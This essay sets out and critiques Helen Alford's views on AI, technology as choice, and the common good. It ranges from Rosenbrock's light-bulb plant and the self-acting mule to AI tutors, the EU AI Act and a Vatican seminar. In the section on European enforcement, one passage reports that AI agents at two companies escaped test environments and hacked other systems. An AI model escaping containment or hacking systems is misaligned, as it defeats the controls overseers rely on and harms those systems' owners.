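# Helen Alford on AI Governance and the Common Good

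## Who Helen Alford is and why she treats technology as a choice

Helen Alford, born in London in 1964, is an English Dominican sister who trained as an engineer. She is president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars that advises the Catholic Church on economics, law, politics and society. She has spoken about artificial intelligence since at least 2020, mostly in interviews. Her central claim is that people make technology and could make it differently. She thinks today's AI follows a pattern of design much older than computers, which puts the machine first and requires workers and society to adapt to it. In her view, governing AI therefore means deciding what it is for as well as limiting the harm it does.

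### Career and office

Alford's father taught organic chemistry, and she studied engineering at King's College, Cambridge. Marroni (2023), who interviewed her for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, lists industrial placements at Michelin, British Aerospace's civil aviation business, the catalytic-converter maker Johnson Matthey and the electronics firm Thomson-CSF, followed by time in Japan and Korea. Her Cambridge doctorate was already about the relation between people and technology, as she told Cernuzio (2020) in an interview for *Vatican Insider*.

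She entered the Dominican order in 1994, according to Catholic-Hierarchy's *Sister Helen Mary Josephine Alford, O. P*, and has taught since the mid-1990s at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas (the Angelicum) in Rome. She was dean of its social science faculty from 2001 to 2013 and became dean again in 2021. Pope Francis made her a member of the Academy in September 2020 (Holy See Press Office, *Rinunce e nomine*, 2020) and its president on 1 April 2023. She is the third woman to hold the office, according to Wooden's *Pope names Dominican sister to lead Academy of Social Sciences* (2023). She was still president in August 2026, when *Sister Helen Alford* (2026), from the French Catholic university UCLy, announced her as a speaker.

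In the letter *Socialium Scientiarum*, John Paul II (1994) founded the Academy to promote the social, economic, political and legal sciences in the light of the Church's social doctrine. He reasoned that the principles of that doctrine last but their application depends on changing circumstances, and that the Church needs people who study these because it has no technical expertise of its own in them. The Holy See describes the Academy as autonomous, with between 20 and 40 members whom the pope names for their competence, whatever their religion. Members include the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Alford told Mayaki (2020), in *Sister Helen Alford*, that the pope sets the members certain topics but that they also decide on their own programme and publish their own research. The Catholic Network's *Church has “guiding role” in driving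 economic reform* describes a typical example of the Academy's work, the February 2025 conference on tax justice, which brought officials from governments and international organisations to the Vatican.

Being president of the Academy does not give Alford authority to teach doctrine. Popes, councils and bishops do that, and the Academy supplies them with material. Her remarks on AI are a scholar's advice, and a Catholic is free to think them mistaken. But shortly after her appointment, she described Pope Francis as the Academy's "number one source" and said that it should support the topics he wanted to work on. Her opinions therefore often start from a papal text, and it takes some care to distinguish her own view from it.

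### The principles she works with

Catholic social teaching is what the Church teaches about economic, political and social life. Its usual starting point is *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical (a papal letter of high teaching authority) in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. According to John Paul II, later popes extended the teaching as new problems arose: class division in the 1930s, then totalitarian rule, post-war reconstruction and the poverty of developing countries.

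Four of its principles matter for Alford's position. The *common good* is the good that a community shares and pursues together, though people disagree about whether it is a goal in itself or a means to individual goals. *Solidarity* is a firm commitment to one another's good and to the common good, and it requires more than sympathy. *Subsidiarity* is the principle that larger bodies should support smaller ones and not take over what the smaller ones can do themselves. For example, a national government should help a town run its schools before considering running them itself. The *universal destination of goods* is the principle that the goods of creation are meant for everyone. It allows private property but limits what an owner may claim.

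### Rosenbrock's light-bulb factory

Alford first drew her view of technology from an engineer and added the theology later. As a student she came across, more or less by chance, a five-page article by Howard Rosenbrock in an engineers' magazine. Rosenbrock was a leading figure in control engineering, the design of systems that regulate machines automatically. Marroni writes that the article changed Alford's life.

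*Engineers and the work that people do* (Rosenbrock, 1981) opens with a plant that was making 800 electric light bulbs an hour in 1979. A chain conveyor carried the parts around an area of about 30 feet by 10. The plant was noisy and the room drab, but the equipment was quite new and conditions were "otherwise not unpleasant". Rosenbrock was troubled by the work that the plant's design left for people to do, not by outdated equipment or especially harsh conditions.

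In Marroni's version, women on the line repeated one movement every three and a half seconds. At 800 bulbs an hour, a bulb comes past every four and a half seconds, so the interview's figure is probably a slip of memory, unless some task came round more often than once per bulb. The argument holds with either figure. An engineer automating such a process mechanises whatever is cheap to mechanise. The few motions that are too awkward or expensive for a machine become somebody's job, so a job that repeats every four seconds can come about without anyone having wanted it.

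Alford drew from this a criticism of her own profession. She told Marroni that engineers of that period put the machine at the centre without thinking about the world around it, because this let them control everything. The alternative was to design the system around people and make the most of their skill, whereas the bulb plant used only their time. Rosenbrock called the process by which engineers eliminate such alternatives the "Lushai Hills effect". Alford pairs his work with an encyclical of the same year, *Laborem Exercens* (1981), in which John Paul II treats technology as both a possible enemy and a possible ally of the worker.

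### The argument

She set out the fullest version in spring 2023, in a conversation with de Carvalho, in *An interview with Sr. Helen Alford, OP*. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. People discover science, because science concerns the principles of the natural order. They make technology, as they make culture.
2. What people make, they can make in more than one way. Technology has had two possible lines of development, a technocentric one and a human-centred one.
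3. Investors put their money into the technocentric line.
4. AI continues that line. Its present form therefore results from earlier decisions, and different decisions could change it.

Alford calls technology *technocentric* when the machine is at its centre, one group benefits and the rest of society has to adapt. She also calls it "monotechnic", a term from the American historian Lewis Mumford. *Human-centred* technology, in contrast, makes human skill more productive and a way of life richer.

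The comparison with culture supports Alford's argument less than it seems to, because people can make something that nobody is able to steer. People made the English language, for example, but no one ever decided how it should be spelled. To show that technology is chosen as well as made, Alford needs a case in which both kinds of technology were really available and somebody with money picked one. Otherwise a sceptic can reply that competition determined the outcome and would lead to the same one again.

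None of these steps depends on religious belief, and economists with no commitment to Catholic doctrine have reached similar conclusions. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that the AI industry makes a design error when it tries to mimic human intelligence, and should instead build tools that extend what people can do. Like Alford, he denies that technology is neutral, arguing that it reflects the interests of those who finance and regulate it.

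Alford's tone on AI has become more negative, but her argument has not changed. In 2020 she called AI's development fundamental and warned Cernuzio against the cliché that it destroys jobs. Catholic News' *What the Church has to say about the social sciences* (2024) dates her podcast with the English and Welsh bishops' conference to December 2024. In the podcast, she described AI as the latest technology to take the skill out of people's work. She borrowed another thinker's word for it, "adversarial", and added that AI now seemed to be removing people from "the intellectual side of things" too, according to CBCEW's *President of Pontifical Academy says Artificial Intelligence has to serve humans*.

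### Two spinning machines

Alford's historical example comes from the cotton industry. In 2020 she spoke of textile machines in the Science Museum in London that look alike but embody different philosophies, one built to make human skill more productive and the other to take it away. In 2023 she said that a skilled spinner built the first in the 1770s, and that Richard Roberts, a professional engineer, built the second around 1830 for factory owners who wanted a machine that a child, or even a monkey, could work. She said the two were equally productive at first, and investment went to the one that anybody could operate.

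Alford names the spinning jenny, but World History Encyclopedia dates James Hargreaves's jenny to 1764, and Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1779 fits her description better. Roberts's invention was a self-acting version of the mule. It dates from 1825, but he patented an improved form in 1830, which probably explains the date she gives.

A mule carries its spindles on a long wheeled carriage that rolls outwards, stretching and twisting the cotton into yarn. The spinner then has the difficult job of unwinding a little yarn from the tip of each spindle, pushing the carriage home and, on the way, guiding the new thread evenly onto the spindles, all at a speed judged by hand and eye. Roberts found a way to make the machine do this. His self-actor is Crompton's mule with the spinner's movements built in, so the two devices hardly belong to separate lines of development. Raman's *From Hand to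 Machine* likewise treats the main spinning machines as a single lineage, in which each design depended on earlier ones. It does support Alford on the early machines, since the spinner's skill and dexterity, together with the quality of the cotton, determined how good the final cloth was.

She is also right about the owners' motive. FEE, an American free-market organisation with no sympathy for the view that capital misdirects technology, gives the same account. Manchester mill-owners asked for the machine, nicknamed the Iron Man, because they were tired of workers who could hold up production and demand higher wages.

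Her claim of equal productivity is less well supported, and she gives no figures for it. It cannot be true of Crompton's original mule, a hand-worked machine with a few dozen spindles, when the mules of 1830 had several hundred. It may well be roughly true of the improved hand mules that Roberts's machine had to compete with, since makers of fine yarn kept using them for decades. But even if the two produced the same amount of yarn, Roberts's machine would have cost a mill-owner less to run because it used cheaper labour. An owner who declined it out of regard for the spinners would have had to compete with neighbours who had bought it.

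*The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, a study of the neighbouring trade, traces how this pressure worked after 1780. Rising demand for cloth pushed up hand weavers' earnings, which made saving their labour so valuable that even rather inefficient power looms became profitable to develop. The looms then devalued the weavers' skill. People made choices of a sort throughout, but prices shaped them, and no one weighed up the result as a whole. Alford partly allows for this. When Cernuzio asked how human-centred development could come about, she named motivation, conviction and incentives for the right policies. Of these, the incentives matter most. If costs steered investment towards machines that replaced skill, conviction among engineers will not redirect it until the costs change.

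The modern debate on what the self-actor did to spinners once it was in the mills goes back to 1974, when Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* and Stephen Marglin's *What Do Bosses Do?* proposed, broadly, that employers organise work to control workers as well as to produce more. *Conflitto e integrazione nell'analisi dell'organizzazione produttiva del capitalismo industriale* (Castellucci, 2022) distinguishes two lines of Marxist-inspired research that followed. American radicals analysed the workplace as a site of conflict, and William Lazonick turned to historical research.

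Lazonick's 1979 study of the self-acting mule complicates Alford's account. Marx, like the factory enthusiast Andrew Ure before him, had expected the machine to eliminate the skilled male spinner, but in Lancashire grown men stayed in charge of the self-actors under the new name of minders. They kept strong unions, negotiated lists of piece rates, and supervised and paid their own assistants. Lazonick explains this mainly by the organisation of work, since owners found it convenient to have minders recruit the assistants and keep them working. The historian Mary Freifeld argued in 1986 that he had accepted too much of the legend about the machine, because the self-actor was never fully self-acting and keeping it running well still took a craftsman's knowledge. If Freifeld is right, Roberts failed to build the machine that Alford describes, whereas Lazonick's account implies that he came much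 closer and the workers kept their position anyway.

Either way, skilled spinners were still working two generations later. Mule spinning still counted as skilled labour in the period that Textile Technology's *Adoption Of Ring Spinning In Lancashire, 1880-1913* (2009) covers. Unskilled workers could run a different machine, the ring frame, and its history supports Alford's thesis better than her own example does. The economic historian Lars Sandberg compared Lancashire with New England. Skilled mule labour was relatively cheap in Britain, so Lancashire used mules for grades of yarn that New England spun on rings. Both regions had access to both machines, but they settled on different ones for the same product.

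That is good evidence that technology alone did not dictate the outcome. It is weaker evidence for choice in Alford's sense, because relative wages and the demand for fine yarn account for much of the difference. The minders' survival also suggests that the bargaining power of existing workers mattered, which Alford leaves out. She places the decision with engineers and those who finance them, but in Lancashire much of it was made on the mill floor, after the machine had been built and paid for.

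### AI that helps doctors

Alford does not think all AI is technocentric. In the 2023 interview she said some of it already makes human skill more productive, as the spinning jenny did, and gave the example of expert systems that help doctors diagnose illness. (Strictly speaking, an expert system applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, whereas most medical AI now learns from data.) She added that when a decision depends on gathering a lot of information, AI does for the mind what steam did for muscle.

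Breast screening is a very favourable case for her argument. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who worked with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results from the same trial had also shown a 44% cut in the work of reading scans. The AI made radiologists more productive, but it also reduced how much of their work a hospital needs. With the same software, a hospital could use the freed hours for longer consultations or to reduce its payroll.

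Diagnosis by AI alone is harder to fit into her scheme. In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* described a study in which the company's system and practising physicians each worked through simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, and the physicians about 20%. The physicians could not use the reference materials that doctors normally consult, which probably widened the gap, and the study did not test everyday complaints. Simulated cases also leave out much of medicine, such as examining a frightened patient or noticing what somebody is not mentioning. Still, diagnosis was the skill Alford had picked out, and the system diagnosed these cases without a doctor's help.

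Her distinction between aiding skill and replacing it therefore has to be about how a machine is used, although the pair in the Science Museum suggests that it is about kinds of machine. A hospital can use the same diagnostic system to advise a physician in the morning and to stand in for one at night. The results also separate two tests that she treats as one: whether technology makes human skill more productive, and what it does "to support life and the goodness of creation as a whole". The jenny can pass both, and so can an aid that makes a radiologist more accurate. But if a system working alone finds illnesses that doctors miss, a hospital that leaves the decision to doctors for the sake of their skill may be choosing worse care for patients. Alford has not said which test should take priority in that case.

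## What AI is for: two meanings of the common good

How to rank those two tests depends on what AI is for. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, a two-page paper Alford wrote with Gabor Ambrus, takes up that question. They drafted it about a year before a conference at the Angelicum on 7 May 2025 and sent it to all speakers and session leaders so that everyone would work from the same ideas. Oikonomia (2025), the journal of the social science faculty, published it that October with an introduction signed by Alford alone. Ambrus is listed first on the paper and no passage is credited to either of them individually, so its argument belongs to both, and only the introduction can be attributed to Alford alone.

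### Fulfilment or facilities

Ambrus and Alford start from Aristotle's idea, adopted by Thomas Aquinas, that the good of any being is whatever fulfils its nature. Human beings reason and choose freely, so their fulfilment has to include reasoning and choosing. Because they also share a bodily, psychological and spiritual nature, some basic elements of a good life are the same for everyone, although a farmer and a nun will live them out very differently. The Thomistic common good is a community's shared goal, which fulfils the community's life much as each person's good fulfils that person.

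That last comparison could mean several things. In *Clarifying the common good*, a paper that grew out of a discussion with Alford, Atkins (2005) separates them by imagining three soldiers who are willing to die for their country. Tom thinks his death will save a larger number of people. Fred thinks that he and his family cannot flourish under an unjust government, so he fights for himself and the others at once. Joe ranks his country above the people in it. Atkins thinks only Fred's reasoning fits easily with Christianity. Alford shares Fred's view, since she writes in her introduction that each person's fulfilment "depends on, and contributes to, the fulfilment of the community".

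Ambrus and Alford contrast this with the procedural common good. They argue that modern societies have largely stopped looking to human nature for guidance and let each person decide what is good, which leaves little for a community to aim at together. When politicians talk about the common good, they usually mean the rule of law, infrastructure, government policy and an economy with results to distribute. In her own, harsher summary, Alford says the mainstream view treats the common good as "no more than a means" to goals that individuals define for themselves.

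This may be a fair description of politicians, but the best liberal defenders of the procedural view hold a richer version of it than the one Ambrus and Alford attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* contrasts Aristotle and most Catholic thinkers, who locate the common interest in a shared activity, with philosophers such as John Rawls, who locate it in people's ability to run their own lives. For Rawls, the common good consists of things like courts, civil liberties and fair access to jobs, but citizens owe one another a concern for these things regardless of how much each personally benefits. Philosophers in this tradition think something is morally wrong with a country whose judges uphold the law only because they are paid well.

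### The burden of thinking

Ambrus and Alford then write that it "goes without saying" that the modern mindset has shaped technology since the industrial revolution, including AI. This gives a philosophical cause for the technocentric development that Alford had earlier attributed to investors. The claim needs more argument than they give it, because mill-owners would have faced the same wage bill whatever their philosophy.

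They continue that if freedom means choosing with as few limits as possible, we might say the modern goal of AI is to free people from "the burden of having to think". They are right to hedge, because the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who insists on setting her own goals has good reason to protect her ability to think, since she needs it to set them.

Their next point is better: AI could lead people to pursue "AI-defined goals that are only seemingly ours". For example, a student might ask a chatbot which degree to take, follow its advice and later describe the choice as her own. This is a failure even by the procedural standard, which assumes that people's goals really are their own, so a liberal can share the worry without agreeing with Aquinas.

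Alford makes a simpler claim in her introduction, leaving out the burden of thinking. People who hold the Thomistic idea of the common good will develop a different kind of AI from people who hold the mainstream one, and the mainstream kind "may well be dangerous to us". As a sign of this, she points out that current discussion is mostly about regulation, by which she means limiting AI's negative effects. This is weak evidence, because governments also regulate medicines heavily, and hardly anyone disputes what medicines are for.

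### A bicycle of the mind

Ambrus and Alford borrow a metaphor from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, to describe an AI that would suit the Thomistic common good. Jobs had seen a comparison of how efficiently different animals move. The condor came first and humans about a third of the way down, but a human on a bicycle easily beat the condor. In the 1990 version that The Marginalian (2011) quotes, Jobs called the computer "a bicycle for our minds". He had been using the comparison for about a decade by then. Elmer-DeWitt's *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’* (2011) reports that Jobs and his colleague Rod Holt tried to rename the Macintosh "Bicycle" in 1981.

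Ambrus and Alford take the phrase to mean AI that does not think for people but creates "more favourable conditions for human beings to think". The metaphor fits in that a cyclist still pedals and steers. But Jobs was impressed by how far a person could get with the machine, while Ambrus and Alford care about how using it changes the person. Cyclists can walk as well as ever without their bicycles, and the metaphor implies that someone who has written with an AI for five years can likewise still write without it. Experiments would have to test whether that is true.

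They also admit that, while mainstream AI follows the modern mindset, a version closer to the Thomistic idea is at the moment "not a realistic scenario". They had planned to invite developers who were working on one. The Angelicum programme (2025) lists a talk by Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff on value-based engineering standards and a session on technical perspectives, which comes fairly close, but no presentation of a particular system.

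Others at the conference were more hopeful about the AI that already exists. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Common Good and Business*, Januard (2025) replied to a talk by the business ethicist Alejo Sison. He accepts that managers now often use AI to spy on employees and set them against one another, but thinks the same technology could correct a worker's mistakes and teach a better method, or help people in different jobs understand one another's point of view. Under strict laws, he would even let it scan messages for signs that someone is ill or in trouble, though an employee might struggle to tell this apart from spying. At a later Angelicum conference, in March 2026, participants considered whether AI can help people grow in virtue, and Catholic Review describes the general answer as "a cautious and qualified no".

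### Resisting harm, and making room for feasts

Because the better AI is not available, Ambrus and Alford ask how the richer idea of the common good can help people resist the harm today's AI does and use what it does well. They sort human needs into three levels: material needs, in which they include social and reproductive needs; the need for knowledge, which they call philosophical or cultural; and the need to relate to God.

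They are most pessimistic about the material level, where they write that the harm AI could do to social justice and democratic equality may prove "more significant than any of AI's potential benefits". They give no evidence for this and do not say how the harm would come about. They also do not weigh it against particular benefits, such as the cancers that AI-supported screening catches. Alford's introduction does not repeat the judgement, so it would be wrong to quote it as hers alone.

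They find the balance less clear on the cultural and spiritual levels. People will increasingly see the world in terms of data and probability, in a culture that already pushes everyone to perform. Artists, scholars and religious people then end up making "products" for their own "brands". An example would be a priest who checks how many people watched his homily, though he could have picked up the habit from social media before he used a chatbot.

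Ambrus and Alford propose communal celebration as an antidote, through local, national and religious feasts. AI could take over much of the performing and leave people more room to celebrate. They recognize that free time alone will not make people celebrate together, and they end with an open question about what would lead people to keep up shared festivities instead of withdrawing into "private worlds". Part of the answer must be material, because a worker whose free time comes from losing her job to a machine may not feel like celebrating.

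### An AI tutor, judged both ways

Ambrus and Alford name education as an area where current AI will cause problems, but they do not work through a case. Suppose a sixteen-year-old uses an AI maths tutor because she needs a certain grade to train as a nurse.

On the procedural view, she chooses the goal, and the tutor succeeds if it helps her reach it. A regulator would check that its answers are accurate, that the company advertises it honestly and keeps her data private, and that pupils from poorer homes can get it too. The regulator would also stop it from doing her graded coursework, because colleges rely on grades. On this view, nothing has gone wrong if she earns the grade but has forgotten the algebra by August.

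On the Thomistic view, the tutor succeeds only if the pupil can do the algebra with it switched off, because understanding is part of what fulfils a creature that reasons. A regulator would want evidence that she can, and would also look at the rest of the class. As Atkins points out, one person's understanding takes nothing from anybody else's, and a teacher with a clear grasp of a subject passes that on. Places on a nursing course, in contrast, are limited. If a tutor raised every pupil's marks without improving anyone's understanding, the class would gain nothing to hold in common. So the regulator might also ask whether pupils still explain things to each other.

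Recent research suggests that one kind of success can occur without the other. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a study of proof-writing in which students with earlier access to AI scored higher on homework but had no significant advantage in the exam, which they took without AI. Heavier users of the chatbot did worse in the exam, but they also tended to be less confident to begin with, which may explain some of the gap.

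Forbidding an AI tutor to give answers may not be enough to improve learning. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) cites an experiment in which an unrestricted coding assistant and a tutor that could not write code both raised students' scores on the tasks, but neither increased what they learned. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most promising results on a delayed test when the AI was part of a routine with a goal of three correct answers in a row, though those gains were only marginally significant.

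The Thomistic check is at least practical. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people practised ten fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then all took a six-question test without AI. A regulator could ask a supplier to run the same kind of test.

England's Department for Education has gone part of the way with *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in schools, to which it added a section on cognitive development in January 2026. Much of *Generative AI* covers filtering, security, privacy and copyright, which a proceduralist would check too. The new section is closer to the bicycle. Under it, a product should begin with hints, show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and report when pupils hand their thinking over to it. These rules govern the product's behaviour and do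 not require a test of what pupils can do alone, although developers should publish a plan with outcome measures.

Announcing the changes, the education secretary said they "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development" (*Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*). The department presents the rules as protection from harm, a focus Alford finds too narrow, but they also promote thinking. Liberals can support them too, because a child has to learn to think before she can choose her own goals.

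The two conceptions disagree more over adults. Suppose a plumber hates writing and has an AI assistant write all his letters to customers. On the procedural view, that is his own business. On the Thomistic view, the judgment depends on what else he does with his mind, which a regulator could find out only by prying.

### Citizens who disagree about human nature

Many people who would have to live under AI rules do not believe in a fixed human nature, or believe in one that has no need of God, so it is hard to see how a government could justify those rules to them by appealing to Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the common good has lost prominence among philosophers for this sort of reason. Atkins, who is on Alford's side, argues that people who do not share the Christian view of human beings can use parts of the idea, but concedes that nobody should expect them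 to readily understand all of it.

Ambrus and Alford do not address the objection, but a decent reply is available to them. Nobody is neutral about what is good for people, including the companies. A firm that builds a writing assistant has to decide whether the assistant will offer a finished paragraph or ask what the user wants to say, and either default rests on some idea of what is good for the user. If such ideas will shape AI anyway, it is better to argue about them openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal, in which citizens keep debating and revising what the common good is.

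They would also not need to agree on everything. Lecture notes from Campion Hall, the Jesuit hall in Oxford, offer two tests for anything that claims to be the common good: it must not systematically exclude anyone from a fair share, and it must not exclude or denigrate any genuine part of the human good. An atheist and a Dominican can apply the first test together, but they will disagree over the second because they have different views of which parts of the human good are genuine.

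The objection therefore succeeds against any law that depends on the spiritual level, but mostly fails against a rule that a maths tutor should leave pupils able to do maths. This gives the Thomistic account a smaller role than its proponents might like, since it has to compete with other views. But the smaller role suits an account that treats free choice as part of human fulfilment, because a state that imposed the good by force would damage it.

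### The Council's own definition

The other difficulty comes from inside the Church. Paragraph 26 of *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world, defines the common good as "the sum of those conditions of social life" that give groups and their members fairly full and easy access to "their own fulfillment" (Holy See translation, 1965). It then lists such conditions, including food, housing, education, work, privacy and the freedom to choose one's state of life. Rawls could have accepted most of that list. According to the Campion Hall notes, too, the document describes means and conditions more than an ultimate good.

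The best reply comes from the two paragraphs before it. In paragraph 24, all human beings have the same goal, God, and in paragraph 25, social life is not an optional extra for them. "Their own fulfillment" therefore cannot mean whatever each person happens to want. *Catholic Social Teaching on the Common Good* (2019) supports this reading. The chapter treats the formula, which dates from a 1961 encyclical, as the modern political part of an older and fuller idea, and describes the formula's purpose as limiting the state's power and protecting the person.

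That preserves the distinction between the two common goods but narrows it. The Council and the proceduralists disagree about what social conditions are for, but they more or less agree that a government's job is to provide them. Courts and roads therefore belong to both accounts, and Ambrus and Alford are wrong if they mean to assign them only to the proceduralists. Their wording suggests they don't, because they also speak of conditions when they describe the AI they would like to see, which would make thinking easier but leave people to do it.

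## Who should govern AI: companies, states and international bodies

Alford has said more about companies than about governments, although the Council's definition leaves governments to provide the conditions in which people can flourish. She has not said very much about either, and her views on both come mainly from two interviews in 2023 and a podcast in December 2024.

### Companies and their engineers

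In spring 2023, de Carvalho asked Alford whether the people who run technology companies take any interest in the Church's thinking. She answered that senior people there appreciate it and realise they need "another vision", but may not know how to put it into practice, which is ultimately up to engineers. She said "it could be done" if Mark Zuckerberg and his peers asked for a profitable interface that also enhanced human dignity, but their engineers have a different objective. She added that many engineers were leaving because they disliked the work, while others stayed even though they saw what social media did to their own children.

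Her answer in Marroni's interview that October is almost word for word the same, so the two are effectively one statement. By December 2024 she was blunter, saying that big tech entrepreneurs, who make huge amounts of money from the existing kind of technology, would accuse her of opposing technological development when she only wants a different kind.

Her claim about Zuckerberg is easy to accept where dignity and profit coincide, as when a messaging app helps both its users and its business by blocking fraudsters. The hard cases are features like the endless feed, which earns money because people find it difficult to stop scrolling. An engineer pursuing both dignity and profit would need to know how much revenue the company was prepared to lose. Zuckerberg could answer that because he controls most of the votes at Meta, but shareholders can replace most chief executives.

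In these interviews, Alford identifies concentrated power as a problem but proposes no remedy, and she does not mention competition law or public ownership. She acknowledged to de Carvalho that strong economic incentives keep people working in the industry, and said that dealing with this takes "grace, prayer, and divine help". She also told Marroni that the world needs new thinking on the scale of Keynes's *General Theory*, which suggests she thinks the economic remedy has yet to be worked out.

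Acemoglu, whose diagnosis is close to Alford's, wants antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI that complements people. Public investment follows from Alford's account, because if human-centred technology lost for lack of financing, a government could provide it. Antitrust fits less well, since breaking up a company leaves its successors with the same reasons to replace labour. The self-acting mule spread in Lancashire even though hundreds of mills competed there. Competition law would do more to address Alford's other complaint, that one group takes the benefit while everyone else adapts.

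### What solidarity would have to do

Alford thinks the drafting of rules for AI is largely done. She said in the podcast that the EU, UNESCO and many others had produced ethical frameworks, and that "it's not like we don't have the tools", according to CBCEW. She said people still have to make sure the frameworks take effect, "and that's where the solidarity comes in".

She did not explain how. In a September 2020 interview, she attributed the financial crisis, the climate crisis and the pandemic partly to "a too individualistic mindset" (Global Sisters Report, *Catholic social teaching has values the world needs, Dominican says*), which suggests what she thinks solidarity has to overcome. Ambrus and Alford likewise write that individualistic thinking cannot properly deal with today's social and systemic problems.

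Suppose an employer uses hiring software that marks down applicants over fifty. None of them can see the pattern, and each might have been turned down anyway. A framework that forbids age discrimination doesn't help them until someone collects the cases, pays a lawyer and puts up with the employer's annoyance. Solidarity would mean that others with no claim of their own, such as younger colleagues, a union or taxpayers who fund an inspectorate, share that burden. It would also have to work between companies and between countries, which is harder because a company that follows a framework can lose business to one that ignores it.

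The Lancashire minders' unions are a better example of this than any Alford gives. The minders also show its limits, because their solidarity did not extend far beyond their own trade, and the assistants they employed earned much less than they did.

### Fines in Europe, promises in America

Alford's phrase "ethical frameworks" covers documents with very different legal force. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI does not bind the states that adopted it, and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were also voluntary. The EU's AI Act is a law that had already entered into force when she spoke, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

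Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

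A first serious test may be close. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

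If those lawyers are right, Europe does lack a tool, and Alford was too confident. Solidarity could then help only by building support for an amendment. If they are wrong, the Commission can act through inspectors and fines, and depends much less on companies feeling committed to anyone. But voters and governments had to support the law for it to pass, and they will have to keep supporting it when a large company threatens to withdraw its products.

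In the United States, much more depends on companies' goodwill. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), signed on 29 September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

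A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Alford's claim is strongest for such commitments, because they achieve little unless staff, customers and journalists keep insisting on them. Some staff may be willing to do so. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably stand to gain from going faster, so the letter is a fair example of solidarity in Alford's sense. But they asked for government action, which suggests they did not think their own commitment would be enough.

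### The "Digital Rerum Novarum" seminar

The Academy took up these questions on 16 and 17 October 2025, at a seminar it organised with Notre Dame Law School. The seminar's abstract, *Digital Rerum Novarum* (2025), gives the aim as creating and using AI for peace, social justice and human development, with particular attention to vulnerable and marginalised people. About fifty experts met at the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican, according to Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, and one of the four themes was global governance and regulation.

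Alford gave opening remarks, along with Cardinal Peter Turkson, the Academy's chancellor, and Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and a principal organiser. The law school's account does not include her remarks, but it reports that speakers discussed an AI arms race and the roles of national and international bodies, and insisted that human beings must keep final authority over how AI is used and governed. These are the speakers' views, though Alford would probably agree with them.

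Some speakers were more specific about institutions than Alford has been. The Berggruen Institute's *Nathan Gardels at Digital Rerum Novarum* reports that Gardels, the think tank's co-founder, called for new global frameworks to manage the concentration of technological power and data. He wanted the computing capacity behind AI to be governed in a way that protects democratic accountability and does not strengthen monopolies. Alford had said ten months earlier that the tools already existed. They could both be right, since the frameworks she mentioned deal mostly with how organisations develop and use AI, while Gardels was concerned with who owns the infrastructure.

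Turner interviewed several participants afterwards in *Pope Leo's AI Moment*. Lisa Schirch, who teaches peace studies at Notre Dame, proposed ethics ratings for technology platforms, like those for food and car safety. These would help people practise solidarity in Alford's sense, because customers cannot favour the better company unless they can tell which it is. Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College, thought a worldwide consensus on the ethics of AI nearly impossible because too many states have interests at stake. He considered the Vatican the only state without a special interest, but it has interests of its own because it runs schools and hospitals all over the world.

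The participants signed a closing statement giving companies, governments and the world's six billion religious believers the duty to keep AI safe, ethical and under human control. Turner found much of the rest similar to statements by universities and nonprofits. Carozza thought the statement valuable but admitted that many statements on AI already existed, and that each seemed to start "from ground zero". He wanted the pope to bring them together in one authoritative text. Alford had also noted how many frameworks there were, but she concluded that people needed to carry them out. The seminar's most practical result was a Latin American network for cooperation on AI development.

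### Whether encyclicals move governments

If frameworks depend on people's willingness to act on them, the Church might help by changing how people think. Alford told de Carvalho that international organisations are more open to this than outsiders suppose. She said the UN held a seminar in New York on John Paul II's 1987 encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, and she thinks the encyclical had "some impact" on the first UN human development report in 1990. She also said that "everyone recognizes" Pope Francis's *Laudato Si'* (2015) as a crucial factor in that year's Paris climate agreement and Sustainable Development Goals.

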